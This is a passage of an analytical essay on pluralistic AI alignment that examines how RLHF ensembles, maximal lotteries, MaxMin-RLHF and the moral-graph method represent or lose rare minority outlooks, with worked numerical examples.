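More importantly, the experiment measured toxicity, not whether the models represented anyone's outlook. A less toxic model might please a minority that finds certain jokes offensive but not one that finds them harmless. Each trained model also has a single way of responding, which compromises between the raters, so disagreement kept in the training data can still be missing from what users see.

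Another of their experiments does show that a group's views can influence a model when the group supplies all the feedback. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives'. But those groups are large. About 11 people in this sample would have held an outlook with a 1 percent share, and their 55 toxicity ratings would have been a very small part of the training data.

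### Matching every question but losing the outlook

Even a system that reproduces the answers to every question perfectly can misrepresent the people who gave them. Suppose 30 percent of people endorse A, 30 percent endorse B, and only 1 percent endorse both. A system that draws its answers to the two questions independently endorses both 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of the time:

| | Real population | Independent answers |
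|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1% | 9% |
| A only | 29% | 21% |
| B only | 29% | 21% |
| Neither | 41% | 49% |

The answers to each individual question match, but the rare combination appears nine times as often as it should. The same error can also make a combination too rare. Suppose 30 percent of the population holds each of ten positions, and 1 percent holds all ten. If the answers were independent, all ten would occur together only about six times in a million. That group's outlook would almost disappear, even though each position would still appear as often as it should.

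A pairwise calibrated ensemble can make the same mistake. It could predict the answers to both questions perfectly with only two reward functions, one with a weight of 0.3 that rewards both A and B and one with a weight of 0.7 that rewards neither. This ensemble would give the outlook that combines A and B a weight of 30 percent instead of 1 percent, and it would leave out everyone who endorses only one of them. An ensemble that represents the real population needs four reward functions. Both ensembles have zero calibration error, so a developer who prefers smaller ensembles would choose the wrong one.

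Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. When there are more than two responses to choose from, data on pairs alone can't always show how many people like each response best. If half of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, people split evenly on every pair and nobody likes B best. If people are instead spread equally over all six possible rankings, they still split evenly on every pair, but a third of them like B best.

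The remedy is to record which answers came from the same person and to reproduce each person's answers as a set. Surveys already record this, so a researcher simulating a population could draw real respondents, with all their answers, instead of drawing answers one question at a time. The ten people's combination would then appear about 1 percent of the time. A chatbot would similarly need to keep the same outlook throughout a conversation, since drawing a new one for each reply would mix several outlooks into one that nobody holds. That still requires enough data about each person to know how their views fit together, which most preference datasets lack.

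### When the system has to choose one action

A chatbot can voice a view in 1 percent of its replies, but a system that sets a hospital's visiting rules has to choose one set of rules. If 99 percent of people prefer one option, recording the other 1 percent's views perfectly doesn't change which option wins a majority vote.

Some randomised voting methods also give the minority nothing. The social-choice survey by Halpern and colleagues describes maximal lotteries, which give each possible response a probability of being chosen. They pick these probabilities so that no other set would, on average, win a majority comparison against them. If three equal groups rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB, each response loses to one other, and the lottery gives each a one-third chance. But when one response beats every other by a majority, the lottery always chooses it, whether that majority is 51 percent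 or 99 percent. The lottery therefore preserves disagreement only when the majority's preferences go in a circle or are tied.

If a system chose each option in proportion to its support, the ten people would get their way 1 percent of the time. That may be fair for frequent decisions with low stakes, such as which music to play in a waiting room. It would be reckless for a decision that can't be undone. And if the 1 percent view were cruel, a system that made 100,000 decisions a day would act on it about 1,000 times.

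### Maximising the reward of the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, does not weigh groups by size. It learns a separate reward for each group of annotators and trains the AI system to make the lowest group reward as high as possible:

**choose the policy that maximises the minimum, over groups, of the group's average reward**

A policy here is the system's way of responding. Suppose 990 people rate one set of visiting rules 1 and a second set 0.6. Another ten people rate the first set 0 and the second 0.8, because only the second lets them keep a religious vigil beside a dying relative. The first set has the higher average, 0.99 against 0.60, but the decision rule chooses the second because its worst-off group gets 0.6 instead of 0. Many people would agree with that choice, since the majority loses something modest and the ten would otherwise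 lose something they consider sacred. Fair PCA uses the same principle to choose the axes that best describe people, rather than to choose a policy.

The rule is vulnerable to exaggeration. Suppose the ten really rate the first set of rules 0.7 and the second 0.8. The rule picks the first set, because its worst-off group gets 0.7, against 0.6 under the second. If the ten claim to rate the first set only 0.5, the rule switches to the second. The ten then gain 0.1 each, while 990 people lose 0.4 each. Annotators could exaggerate their ratings of responses strategically, or they could simply express themselves more strongly than others.

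An extreme group poses a bigger problem. If ten people rate every acceptable option below everyone else's lowest rating, they are always the worst-off group, and the rule always selects the option they dislike least. A group that wants to deny others their rights would have the same power, so options need to meet a minimum moral standard before anyone applies the rule.

Comparing groups also requires a common scale, which pairwise choices do not provide. In a Bradley–Terry model, adding 5 to all of one group's scores changes none of the predicted choices, because only differences between scores matter. But it can change which group appears worst off. Developers therefore have to decide how to put the groups' scores on one scale, and that decision can determine the result. A single comparison per person can't distinguish indifference from strong, opposite preferences, so developers would also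 need evidence of how strongly people feel. Halpern and colleagues mention response times as one possible source, though ratings and interviews are more direct.

Like Fair PCA, the rule protects only groups that have been identified, and Chakraborty and colleagues' method finds them by clustering. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues add that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that preferences change with context, so fixed groups may be the wrong unit to protect.

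### Ranking values by how wise people think they are

The moral graph replaces both head-counts and group rewards with judgements about which values are wiser. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried it with 500 Americans chosen to match the population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl asking for advice about an abortion. The procedure then had four steps:

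1. GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what a good answer should pay attention to, and turned this into a short description called a values card.
2. GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one participant's value to another's.
3. Participants read three such stories each and said whether the person had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the graph gained an arrow from the first value to the second.
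4. PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages, scored the values. A value scores highly if many arrows lead to it, especially from other values that score highly.

The result was a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows. A value can enter the graph because one person described it, and rank near the top even if hardly anyone else thought of it. This is an advantage over methods that start from how common a view is. The method also comes closer to giving rare opinions the hearing Mill wanted for them, because participants see a reason for each change.

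Klingefjord and colleagues say the process often brings values from people with direct experience to the top, but they give detailed evidence on only one value. In 60 interviews, participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in those interviews, which the researchers call "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22 percent of them, or about 13. As the researchers added more participants' judgements, this value rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in the ranking by direct votes.

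The result is encouraging, but it concerns one value in one scenario. The researchers also use experience as a proxy for expertise without showing that the experienced participants' values were wiser. The 60 interviews make up 12 percent of the sample, so the test doesn't involve a very rare outlook. And many people without the experience can readily accept the value of helping someone make her own informed choice.

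A value that most people reject would be harder to protect, because each arrow in the moral graph needs majority agreement. The graph separates how many people hold a value from how many find it wise when they encounter it, but the second measure is still a count of people. It can help a neglected view that others find persuasive, but not one that the majority still dismisses after hearing the case for it. The Germantown protesters' opposition to slavery in 1688 might have been either.

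The stories are another weakness. GPT-4 wrote them so that each change would look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway participants. A useful check would be to show some people the same two values in the opposite order. If they also called that change a gain in wisdom, their judgements would reflect the story rather than the values. There were also few judgements per arrow, since 500 people reading three stories each can supply an average of at most 15.

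When participants saw where their own value had ended up, 89 percent considered its place fair, although a small group could be dissatisfied without lowering this overall figure much. The study didn't train a model on the graph, so it doesn't show how a system would act on a value that won.

The moral graph helps least when a decision really does set people against each other. Klingefjord and colleagues think many conflicts disappear once people describe what they care about instead of repeating slogans, and they left out the cases, about 4 percent, where no value could reconcile the two sides. They say their process can't resolve conflicts over power, in which one side has to lose, and suggest voting or separate models for different people. Voting brings back the majority's advantage, and separate models don't help when everyone has to live with the same decision.
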